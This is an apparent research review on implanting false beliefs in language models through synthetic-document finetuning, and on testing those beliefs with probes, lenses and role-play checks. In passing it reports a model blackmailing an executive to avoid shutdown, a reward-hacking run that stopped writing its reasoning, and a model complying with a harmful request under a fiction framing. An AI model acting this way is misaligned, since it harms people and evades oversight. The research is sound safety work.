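An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper presented compression as the cause. The current version withdraws that claim because two experiments designed to support it failed under the new measure.

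One of them gave each type of problem several false rules and chose among them at random. The correct solution was more probable in 47.0 per cent of the simple comparisons with one false rule, and in 79.1 per cent with two. Its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. The second rule had only split the remaining probability between two false answers.

The other experiment made a single false rule longer to describe. The rule added an entry from a table to the product a × b, with the entry chosen by the remainder when a is divided by the table's length. A longer table takes more space to describe, so under the compression argument the correct answer should do better against it. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent with one entry, 51.9 with four, 52.6 with 16 and 51.3 with 64.

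The one-entry result also complicates the finding about consistent errors, because the correct answer did better than frequency predicts even though the incorrect rule added the same number every time. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. Training can apparently filter out some consistent falsehoods, but it isn't clear which ones.

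Predictability explains the results somewhat better than length. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors fixed and varied how they were assigned to problems. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error. For example, a 7 might mean "add three", so the answer given for 37 × 4 would be 151 instead of 148. The shares below are for problems the models had not seen in training.

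| How the corpus chose each error | Share for the correct answer across the five model sizes |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5 to 56.8 per cent |
| One false rule for everything | 49.3 to 50.7 per cent |
| By the last digit of a number in the problem | 43.1 to 44.7 per cent |

When only the correct answer and the error selected by the false rule are compared, the 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer 65.1 per cent of the probability, so the bottom row doesn't show a preference for the false rule. The correct answer's share fell below half because the model also gave probability to other errors on the list, perhaps because it was less certain of the arithmetic. We can't tell from Krestnikov's saved results whether that is the reason.

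### Frequency and the answer a model gives

A model can answer correctly even when it gives correct solutions no more probability than all the errors combined. If correct solutions have half the probability and 12 different errors divide the rest, a program that always picks the most probable token will often produce the correct solution. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8 per cent of test problems this way when trained on random errors, and 35.5 per cent when trained on consistent errors. Many sources that make different errors therefore reduce a model's accuracy less than the same number repeating one error.

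Random errors can also outnumber correct solutions and still do limited damage. When Krestnikov paired each correct solution with four random errors, the correct one received 36.1 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent expected from frequency alone. Outnumbering the correct solutions had a much larger effect when the errors were consistent. Models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the solutions were false, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent were.

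### From arithmetic to facts

Krestnikov also changed the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text. In the consistent version, "France" became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo" throughout. Models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of comparisons, so they showed no preference for the true version.

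When random names replaced the originals, models preferred the true paragraph about 70 per cent of the time. A paragraph had a median of eight names, each with many possible replacements, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would prefer the true paragraph in nearly every comparison. The 70 per cent figure is therefore not evidence of a preference for truth. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible errors isn't practical. Paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and even an 86-million-parameter model trained only on true text gave the right name just 5.6 per cent of the total probability.

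The result on consistent errors therefore applies to ordinary text better than the result on random errors. Facts are also likely to be less protected against errors than arithmetic. A model can work out 37 × 4 from other multiplications, so the correct answers support each other, but it can't work out from facts about other bridges that the Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931. A false date can fit the surrounding facts as well as the true one, particularly if the documents also change the bridge's age and the name of the mayor who opened it to match.

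However, these models began with no knowledge. A pretrained model already strongly tends to give the true date for a famous bridge before it trains on a false one.

### Learning which sources agree with the rest

The simplest explanation of how a model chooses between rival claims is that it gives the answer that appeared most often near the subject in its training text. Kang and Choi (2023) studied how this pattern, called co-occurrence, affects models' factual knowledge. But two terms can appear together without the text asserting a link between them, a distinction reflected in the title of *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024). For example, "The bridge did not open in 1938" puts the bridge and the year as close together as a sentence saying that it did.

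Frequency also can't explain why a model would prefer one of two claims that appear equally often. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each ten biographies, five in one style and five in another. The biographies in one style gave a different birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer from those in the other. After finetuning Meta's Llama 2 7B on the biographies, they checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability.

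The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version for 63.9 per cent of details, where 50 per cent would mean style made no difference. It favoured newspapers over social media for 60.7 per cent, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text for 59.5 per cent. The preference for newspapers over novels was much stronger for birth dates (80.1 per cent) than for employers (55.0 per cent). It remained when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just favouring text that resembled the test.

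Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which features of a text predict that other texts will agree with it. For example, newspapers usually agree with other sources, while novels describe invented people and events. To test this, they made up two groups of newspapers, A and B, that contradicted each other about every person. For some people, they added plain biographies that supported one side or the other. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each side.

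When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. When most of the added biographies supported group A, the model also favoured A's version for people who had no added biographies. The model had therefore learned something from the repetition about the source as well as about the individual facts.

The same method changed the existing preference for newspapers. The preference disappeared when both styles had equal support, and it reversed when novels had nine supporting biographies for every one that supported newspapers. This shows that agreement can produce or remove such a preference during finetuning. It doesn't prove that pretraining produced the original preference in the same way, which Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test.

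Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect with labels that had no prior meaning. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases, and trained Pythia-2.8B in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the aliases. A random string of letters marked each definition. Definitions with one string always fitted the answers, while those with a second string never did.
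2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, again with both strings, but without any questions and answers.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the model used the definitions marked with the reliable string more than the others. The difference was small but statistically significant. It grew when the string predicted accuracy better in the first stage, and disappeared when only half the definitions it marked were accurate.

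The model still absorbed some of the unreliable definitions. In the first stage, a wrong definition made its answers slightly worse than no definition did, even though the training data included correct answers to other questions about the alias. In a more direct test, where the model had to name the person behind an alias, a third string it had never seen did better than the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, so their result supports a limited version of learned trust.

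### Why a denial can teach the claim

Training on the sentence "The Marrowby Bridge did not open in 1938" makes "1938" more probable after "did not open in", just as training on the cake documents made "450" more probable.

A model trained on a sentence saying that a bridge did not open in 1938 could reduce its loss on that sentence in two ways. It could learn to predict "1938" after "did not open in" without changing what it predicts after "opened in". Or it could strengthen a general link between the bridge and 1938, which would make the year more likely after both phrases. The loss contains no separate penalty for answering "1938" when someone later asks when the bridge opened.

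A disclaimer at the top of a document has the same weakness on a larger scale. "The document below is false" takes only a few tokens, and if the next 500 describe the 1938 opening as fact, the model trains on all of them, just as it would without the disclaimer. It might learn that false statements tend to follow disclaimers, which would help it predict the document but wouldn't necessarily stop it from repeating the contents elsewhere. Models trained on SDF documents with a tag at the start still gave the false answer when the tag was absent. The tag carried no warning, but the result shows that a model doesn't automatically confine what it learns to text with the same opening.

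Supplying the right answer should help more than only denying the wrong one. In "The bridge opened in 1931, not 1938", the model has to predict "1931" after "opened in". Training on this sentence makes "1931" more likely there and "1938" less likely, which a bare denial doesn't do. The sentence still trains the model to produce "1938" after "not", so the order of the words could matter.

### Tests of denial, fiction and expert rejection

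There is little experimental evidence on which kinds of denial work. In a small variation on their experiment, reported in a footnote, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not" and left out the first stage of training. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested with direct questions about who an alias stood for, but not when tested with questions about the person's life, such as the country they lived in. This mixed result suggests that "not" changed what the model learned without reliably blocking the association.

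By contrast, Pythia-12B responded strongly to "not" when the denial was in the prompt with the question. To use a denial from its training data, a model has to store the denial with the claim and recall both when answering the question.

Informal finetuning tests posted on an online forum, prompted by a paper on "negation neglect", compared ways of marking a document as false. Stating plainly that the document was false had little effect. Attributing the document to a well-known fiction author, or adding a credible expert who rejected its claim, made the model significantly less likely to adopt the claim. The experimenter kept the added passages roughly equal in length, so the extra words alone probably don't explain the difference. The initial explanation was that fiction and expert rebuttals look more like text the model had seen in pretraining than an abstract label does.

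A commenter objected that the tests used only one claim. If an expert's rejection of a story about an athlete mentions that she never won a medal, the model may learn that fact about her rather than learn to pay more attention to experts. The experimenter agreed that the result was largely due to wording, or to the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. Any mention of athletics or medals made a large difference, and the benefit of general denials was hard to reproduce.

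The initial ranking of fiction, experts and plain denial is therefore weak evidence. The discussion does suggest that a specific rebuttal works better than a general warning. This fits the way the loss works, because a rebuttal with relevant details contains tokens that support a different answer, while a warning leaves the claim's sentences as the only text about the subject. Testing the same warning on many unrelated claims, including some with no such details, would show whether the warning itself has any effect.

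Li's biographies test fictional style on a larger scale, but they do not test an explicit "fiction" label. The novel versions opened with phrases such as "Once upon a time", yet the model assigned a higher probability to the novel version than to the newspaper version for 36.1 per cent of details. The fictional style reduced the novels' influence but did not prevent the model from learning from them. Each novel version was also contradicted by a newspaper version. A fictional story that nothing contradicted might have more influence, since no other training text would supply an answer.

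### Correcting a claim after the model has learned it

Further training can overturn an established answer, as SDF does when it replaces 350°F with 450°F. Training on documents that state the truth should also be able to restore the original answer, and this might be easier because the true claim fits the rest of what the model learned in pretraining. But by then the model may have linked the false claim to many other topics, and a correction that changes its answer to a direct question might leave those links in place.

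Le-Cascarino studied this in *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a small project for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Le-Cascarino used SDF to insert claims in one phase of training, then tried to reverse them in the next. The project tracked the model's performance on 34 questions through both phases and compared reversal across framings. With so few questions, that comparison can't be precise. If four framings had eight or nine questions each, two answers would change a framing's score by more than 20 percentage points.

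Further work would need to separate the effect of document order from the effect of the documents themselves. In an ordinary correction, the true documents come last, but they may also be clearer, more numerous or more plausible than the false ones. Researchers could measure the effect of order by training one model on the true documents first, another on the false ones first, and a third on a shuffled mixture.

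*Fresh in memory* (2025) shows that models at least retain information about the order in which they were trained on different material. Researchers finetuned a model in six stages, with five passes through the data in each. For each stage, they then averaged the model's internal activations on test prompts about that stage's material. The six averages lay roughly along a straight line, in the order of training. A line based on only the last two stages also put the earlier ones in the right order. Further tests indicated that the model could use this information when asked about the order.

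A model could in principle use such a record to favour its most recent information. But the six-stage experiment did not test whether a later document corrects an earlier one, so the result shows only that the record is available. The experiments on trusted sources also suggest that if earlier training has taught a model that a source tends to disagree with everything else, the model may learn less from a correction in that source's style, even when the correction comes last.

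Developers can sometimes remove a false claim without corrective documents. If they trained the claim in with a low-rank adapter and kept the adapter separate, they can remove it and recover the original weights exactly. They can also go back to an earlier copy of the model, but they lose whatever else it has learned since. Neither option helps when the claim was in the pretraining text, because no earlier version had learned everything except the claim.

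## Does the model believe the implanted claim or only repeat it?

A model trained on the cake documents answers 450°F. An untrained model can give the same answer if its prompt contains the false claim. Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether a claim goes any deeper than the answer in either case. They measured belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts:

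- **Generality.** The model uses the claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly.
- **Robustness.** The model keeps to the claim when it checks its own answer, or when someone argues against it.
- **Internal representation.** The model's internal activity on the claim resembles its activity on true statements.

On these tests, models trained with SDF often used a false but plausible claim as they would ordinary knowledge. Putting the claim in the prompt affected nearly as many tasks, but the model gave it up after a little questioning. Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout. Claims that contradict basic science or history remained fragile even after SDF. It is harder to show that a model isn't just playing along, and these tests do so only partly.

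### Prompting, editing and finetuning

Slocum and colleagues ran these tests on their 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared SDF with two alternatives. Nine of the claims were egregious, and the other three groups had five claims each.

For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between the true and false universe contexts. That prompt worked better than pasting the false universe context into the system prompt.

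Mechanistic editing tries to find where a model stores a fact and overwrite it there. Slocum's group used an algorithm called AlphaEdit, which treats a grid of weights W in a feed-forward block as a lookup table. The activations for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, form a list of numbers k. The product Wk is another list, which carries the associated fact. To replace 350°F with 450°F, the algorithm looks for a change Δ to the weights that meets two conditions:

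(W + Δ)k = v and Δk₀ = 0

The list v leads to "450°F", and k₀ stands for activations from unrelated text, in this case 20,000 Wikipedia samples. The first condition changes the fact, and the second leaves other facts alone.

This suits an edit such as moving the capital of France to Rome. A universe context is harder because the researchers had to split its many connected claims into separate edits. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding words to identify it also changes k, since the activations at the end of the subject reflect everything before it, and the edit then attaches to that wording. Writing several versions of each edit didn't consistently help. The poor results that follow come from editing in complicated stories and may not apply to single facts.

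### Using the claim in other tasks

Three kinds of test measured generality. Downstream tasks were jobs such as writing code for a smart oven. Causal implications were questions about a consequence of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. Fermi estimates were rough calculations from a few assumptions, such as the bakery maintenance budget in the experiments on document variety.

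The prompted and SDF models tended to respond as if the claim were true, though much less so for egregious claims. The edited models usually didn't respond this way. In one example, a university committee asks whether finance students should take courses in psychology. The SDF and prompted models recommend it and cite the invented research on traders and Fibonacci ratios. The edited model gives arguments for both sides and doesn't mention Fibonacci.

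Some effects extended beyond the specific claim or the language of the training documents. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. SDF models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers when Slocum's group questioned them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

However, the scoring may exaggerate how much the models reasoned from the claims. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the responses and, for causal implications, was instructed to treat a response that never mentioned the false claim as generally fitting the truth. A model that brings up the claim more often will score higher under that rule. SDF models tend to bring up their subject anyway, and a prompted model has the claim in its prompt.

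If the implanted claim changed a model's estimate without being mentioned, that would be better evidence of belief, but single answers are hard to interpret. When asked for the annual tuition revenue from courses combining psychology and finance, the SDF model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the edited model $23.4 million. The SDF model assumed 68 students per course, while the others assumed 20 and 25. That could be because it inferred that the Fibonacci research had made such courses popular, or it could be chance.

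### Scrutiny, critique and debate

In August 2022, Kansas rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. One of the false claims was that the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent.

Slocum's group tested self-scrutiny with a system prompt telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that voters had defeated it. Across the 24 claims, this instruction reduced false answers only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted models.

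This is a real difference, but the two models face different tasks. The prompted model still has its original weights, so it can go back to its old answer by disregarding part of the prompt. SDF has made the old answer less likely in the weights themselves. An SDF model might therefore keep giving the false answer because it has no easy way to reach the true one, whatever it "thinks" of the claim. (The same could be true of a person with a false memory, and we would still call that a belief.)

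In the critique test, the model had to find what was wrong with an answer that supported the false claim. The SDF model quibbled about whether an abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model corrected the result and added that 59 per cent had voted against. SDF models generally missed the falsehood for all but the least plausible claims.

In the third test, Claude 4 Sonnet tried to talk the model out of the claim in a four-turn debate. SDF models mostly stuck to the claim and often argued back with details from the universe context, while prompted models often abandoned it. But in the Kansas debates that Slocum and colleagues print, Claude never states the real result. It argues that such a narrow victory couldn't have had such immediate legal effects. Narrow votes often do, so the argument is weak and easy to resist.

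Evidence had much more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true universe context, the SDF models gave far fewer false answers. The original model was also strongly affected when the search returned the false context, even though it had learned the true claim. Both results fit the experiments on documents in the prompt, where models readily follow a document that contradicts what they have learned. The drop in false answers is therefore not a sign that the implanted claim was especially shallow. It is still a practical limit on SDF, since a model with access to a search engine may find the truth.

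### The inverse-cube model

Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two masses as

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In the false version, the bottom of the fraction is r³. Doubling the distance then divides the force by eight instead of four.

After SDF, the model used the inverse-cube law when it solved physics problems. But when Slocum's group showed it a text containing the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as the error. Egregious claims in general did badly in this critique test and when the model read both universe contexts and chose between them.

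It isn't clear which of these answers we should call the model's belief. The training documents routinely applied the false law, so a physics problem resembles them. A request to find an error resembles pretraining text in which people correct mistakes about gravity. Finetuning may have changed the model's answer to the physics problem and left its answer to the error-finding request mostly unchanged. For a plausible claim about a little-known event, the pretraining text may contain few such corrections.

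Small changes to the request also affected how well models found falsehoods. They sometimes did better when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves.

### More time to think

A model might abandon an implanted claim if it reasoned for longer. Slocum and colleagues tested this with six claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, asking the model to imagine it had from five seconds to a full working day, and cutting off or extending its reasoning at a fixed length. Each time, they told it to think critically and look for contradictions.

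None of these consistently reduced the false answers. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example, it wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens, a few pages of text, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum's group also points out that developers haven't trained models to question their own factual knowledge, so a future model that could do this might behave differently.

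SDF implanted false claims at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Slocum's group also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing SDF before using SDF on it, and this did not make the false claims harder to implant.

### Truth probes

The third part of belief depth looks inside the model. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations h at the last token of a statement and estimates whether the statement is true:

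P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the number b belong to the probe, not the language model. Researchers fit them to statements they already labelled true or false. Slocum's group used 200 statements about the categories of real things, such as whether a certain Colombian business was a company or a plant. If the probe also works on other subjects, w seems to pick out something that true statements have in common.

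They then applied the probe to questions about each implanted claim, once with the true answer and once with the false one. The claim passed on a question only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false. Claims implanted by SDF mostly passed, except for the most egregious. Claims in the system prompt also mostly passed, even though the same models had abandoned them under scrutiny.

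An ordinary probe therefore can't distinguish a claim that withstands questioning from one that doesn't. When Slocum's group added the self-scrutiny instruction to the prompt, the probe's readings fell more for the prompted models than for the SDF models. The readings seem to depend on the answer a model is currently likely to give.

### A probe that looks for the implant

The ordinary probe's training data contains no implanted claims, so the probe can't learn features specific to them. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, with the implanted false claims labelled false, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every subject.

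A claim can pass the ordinary probe and fail the adversarial one because activations contain more than one kind of information. Suppose there were only two numbers, x and y, with these invented values:

| Statement | x | y | Ordinary probe: x | Adversarial probe: x − 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary falsehood | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Implanted truth | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
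| Implanted falsehood | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

A positive score means "true". On ordinary statements, x alone separates truths from falsehoods, so the ordinary probe can classify them without using y. The implanted falsehood has nearly the same x as a truth, so the ordinary probe classifies it as true. The adversarial probe was trained on other implanted falsehoods with a high y, so it classifies this one as false.

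The adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all five SDF claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues describe these eight claims as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. This means only that their method failed to find a linear boundary that also worked on the claim left out when fitting the probe. A more complex classifier might find a difference. The claims about later events were also the easiest case, since the model had no true answer to overwrite.

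A probe can also flag a claim that the model does not disbelieve. Slocum's group examined what an adversarial probe relied on by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The probe's weights were negative for features that respond to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected of a truth probe. They were also negative for a feature that responds to "what if" scenarios, and positive for features that respond to things that are normal or conventional.

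The last of these may have little to do with truth. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, because the writing model kept presenting the false claims as unexpected. The probe may have learned to detect that tone. The 20 implanted truths were meant to keep the probe from simply detecting synthetic training, but they can't rule out every such clue. The hypothetical feature is more interesting because it suggests that the model represents some implanted claims a little like suppositions.

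### One model for any claim

Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model that takes a claim from a marked tag in its prompt and is meant to treat it as its own knowledge. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF. The training loss covered only the document that followed the tag. They included some true claims so that the tag wouldn't come to signal a falsehood. They also included ordinary questions where the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant, so that the model would learn when to ignore it.

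The belief rate is the share of responses that fit the claim without naming the tag or the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the model's reasoning. The main model was Qwen3-8B, trained on 100 documents per claim and tested on claims that never appeared in its training. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. After the first 100 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

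Adding more documents about each claim helped less. In a separate test with only 40 training claims, increasing the number of documents per claim from 1 to 500 raised the belief rate from 0.21 to 0.32. This makes sense if the model is learning a general rule about the tag, because 500 documents about one claim are still one example of the rule.

The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made them easier. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training claims and 0.6 after 4,000. A bigger concern is that the largest model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the false answer about 90 per cent of the time, but its belief rate never exceeded 0.2 because it usually attributed the claim to the prompt.

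A response that counts as belief can still look like compliance. Sutradhar and Roger give an example in which the tag claims that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The question is how many years separate Facebook and Python "based on this account". In its reasoning, the model calculates the answer from the date in "the given account". The judge counted this as belief without a citation, though the model openly relied on someone else's account.

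### Push-back, and training against the measure

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on one of their test claims. The tag-trained model did nearly as well as these models on causal implications and Fermi estimates for most kinds of claim. It did worse on downstream tasks, where it cited the prompt more often, and on claims about events after its training data ended.

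In the main comparison, the tag-trained model was also easier to talk out of a claim than the SDF models were. In the push-back test, the user asks about the claim, objects that reliable sources contradict it, and then insists that authoritative references state the opposite. A conversation counts only if the model asserts the claim at both the start and the end. In a run with 80 claims, the original model met this standard in 0.6 per cent of conversations and the tag-trained model in 47 per cent. The SDF models also did better on questions that assume the truth, such as a request for ferry routes with a view of New York's skyline when the implanted claim puts the city in the Himalayas.

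To stop the model from citing the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make rewarded responses more likely. A response received a reward of 1 if it was consistent with the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as a source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the belief rate, and the share of claims that survived push-back rose to 55 per cent.

But the reward is almost identical to the belief rate. They warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without holding the claim any more firmly, so a high belief rate is weaker evidence of belief after this training than before it. One of their failed runs shows how this can happen. The model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, which left little text in which to mention the tag, and its belief rate reached 1.0.

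Pushing back on the model's claim is a somewhat better check, because the reward didn't cover long arguments with a user. But rewarding a model for asserting a claim could make it more stubborn in general.

The original purpose was to make a model believe that a safety test was real. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B plays an email assistant that learns it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The trained model used the affair as blackmail in 8 of 120 runs when the tag included a claim that the mailbox was real, and in 13 of 120 without the claim. It had described the scenario as a test in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so the claim had little to change. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed the tag's statements about its own situation.

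### Reading falsity with the Jacobian lens

Since the model's words were no longer reliable evidence, Sutradhar and Roger also looked at its activations. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last, ignoring the changes that later layers make. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a grid of numbers J for each layer, which approximates how a small change at that layer would carry through to the end:

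word scores = U · norm(Jh)

Here h is the activations at that layer, norm is the rescaling the model applies after its last layer, and U turns the result into a score for every token. The lens can show words related to what the model is processing that never appear in its response.

Sutradhar and Roger took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer and counted how many were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count in the middle layers just after the model reads the claim.

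| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | The false claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |

When the original model reads a false claim, its activations point towards words for falsity. The tag-trained model's activations point towards those words about as little for false claims as for true ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so using a lens made for the original model doesn't explain the difference.

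These results could still have an explanation other than belief. In another test, which put false statements from a public dataset in the system prompt without a tag, the original model's count was 1.74 and the trained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34. Training had therefore reduced the signal for false statements in general, including those outside the tag. Perhaps the models had learned not to check the claims in their system prompts, which isn't the same as accepting them.

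Before reinforcement learning, the readings also did not predict which claims the tag-trained model would defend. Across 80 claims, the rank correlation between the falsity count and survival under push-back was 0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.26). The model showed almost no sign of treating the claims as false, but in more than half of the conversations it did not maintain them. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, in the expected direction.

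### Believing or playing a part

A model that responds to a prompt by role-playing will also give the false answer, use it in tasks and perhaps defend it. In an informal experiment posted online, a system prompt told a model to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. The model scored 100 per cent on all four measures that Wang and colleagues had used for SDF, and 100 per cent or nearly so when the experimenter added instructions meant to expose a shallow belief.

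Slocum and colleagues tried a similar prompt and got a different result. Their model kept up the pretence well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but gave far fewer false answers when told to scrutinise its reasoning. They conclude that SDF models, whose false answers hold up under that instruction, aren't simply pretending. The honey experiment makes this less certain, because a model can evidently keep pretending despite some instructions to be sceptical. Whether it does may depend largely on whether it treats the new instruction as part of the pretence.

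*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites a 2023 argument by Shanahan and colleagues that role-play is the best way to understand everything a chatbot does. It also discusses Chalmers's distinction between a model that only plays a role and one that has realised it. If the ordinary helpful assistant is itself a role, the question of belief becomes whether the claim is now part of that default role or belongs to a character that a prompt has called up.

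Slocum's group trained models on conversations that supported a false claim, under a system prompt explaining that the claim was false and that the model must pretend otherwise. When they removed the system prompt, the models no longer gave the false answer. By contrast, a warning at the top of every document, even one that listed which parts were false, reduced the false answers only for egregious claims.

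Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend makes training change a separate, role-playing part of the model. A simpler possibility is that a model told to pretend already gives the false answers high probability, so the loss is low and training changes little. On either account, ordinary SDF differs because the false answers appear in the default assistant without a prompt to elicit them.

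### Harmful claims as a check

Another proposal is to test the model in situations where acting on the false claim could hurt someone. Developers train models to avoid harming users, so a model that is only pretending to believe the claim should stop, while one that does believe it would see no danger.

The honey experimenter tried this with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, using questions from people who planned to drink it undiluted. The results were hard to interpret, and a reader pointed out that the finetuned model didn't seem to have learned the claim well. The reader suggested using a claim that is harmless until someone combines it with another fact. For example, a model could learn that uranium is lighter than air, and a user could then ask about jumping off a building on a uranium surfboard.

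Slocum and colleagues ran a larger version, with scenarios where acting on the false claim would cause real harm. A model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did, both for subtle falsehoods and for events before its training cutoff. This is some of the better evidence that SDF does more than make a model role-play.

Judging belief by whether a model gives a dangerous answer assumes that the model avoids harm in the same way inside and outside a role, which isn't always so. The honey experimenter gave DeepSeek's R1 a prompt that described a fictional set-up and labelled it as fiction. R1 acknowledged the fiction in its reasoning but still complied with a harmful request. A dangerous answer therefore doesn't prove belief. A safe answer doesn't disprove it either, since a model may have learned to refuse any question about drinking bleach, regardless of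 how it would answer other questions about bleach.

### What the internal measurements can settle

The probes and the lens test only whether a model processes an implanted claim the way it processes statements it represents as false. After SDF, it mostly doesn't do this for plausible claims. This is evidence against one form of pretending, in which the model asserts the claim while still representing it as false.

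They don't show what the model would register while absorbed in a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing truth and lie probes on models playing characters who deny facts. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the prompt also included earlier replies in character, often because they tracked something that only correlated with truth in their training examples, such as whether the response followed instructions or how likely it was. A false claim in a system prompt could pass Slocum's ordinary probe for the same reason.

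The paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the assistant's default belief, even if it fits the character. By that standard, an SDF model that recommends 450°F to an ordinary user may not be lying, because SDF has changed the default. The paper also presents a new probe that separated true from false statements during role-play. Testing both SDF models and models told to pretend with this probe would be fairer than using the ordinary probe, which gives similar readings whether a claim is in the weights or the prompt.

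## How far does the change spread to related facts, opinions and the model's account of itself?

A model that has learned the false cake claim also answers some other questions differently. Some of these changes follow from the claim, such as budgeting for wear on hotter ovens. Others are unrelated to it; for instance, the model may become more likely to accept that an invented river exists. Documents can also shift a model's opinions and its account of itself, but there is less evidence that they change what it does.

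### Related facts

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a truth probe to track three false claims in two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The claims concerned cake baking, a new dwarf planet, and arithmetic whose results depend on location. For each claim, the experimenter prepared 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true, 20 negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated controls, such as "Sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins." For example, if astronomers found a dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025.

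The table shows the average probability of truth that the probe gave before and after SDF.

| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
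| Sums | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Sums | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the 3B model, the probe's ratings of related statements rose for all three claims. Its ratings of the control statements also changed, though training should not have affected them, so part of the rise may be general drift. In the 8B model, the control ratings changed much less, and the ratings of related statements rose only for the claim about sums. This result is the best evidence here that a claim spread to related statements. The dwarf planet claim was a poor test because the probe already rated it as probably true before training.

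The readings are also inconsistent with each other. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but for the cake claim in the 3B model, the two averages added up to 0.88 before training and 1.09 afterwards. Training raised the average for the related statements by 0.27 but lowered the average for their negations by only 0.06.

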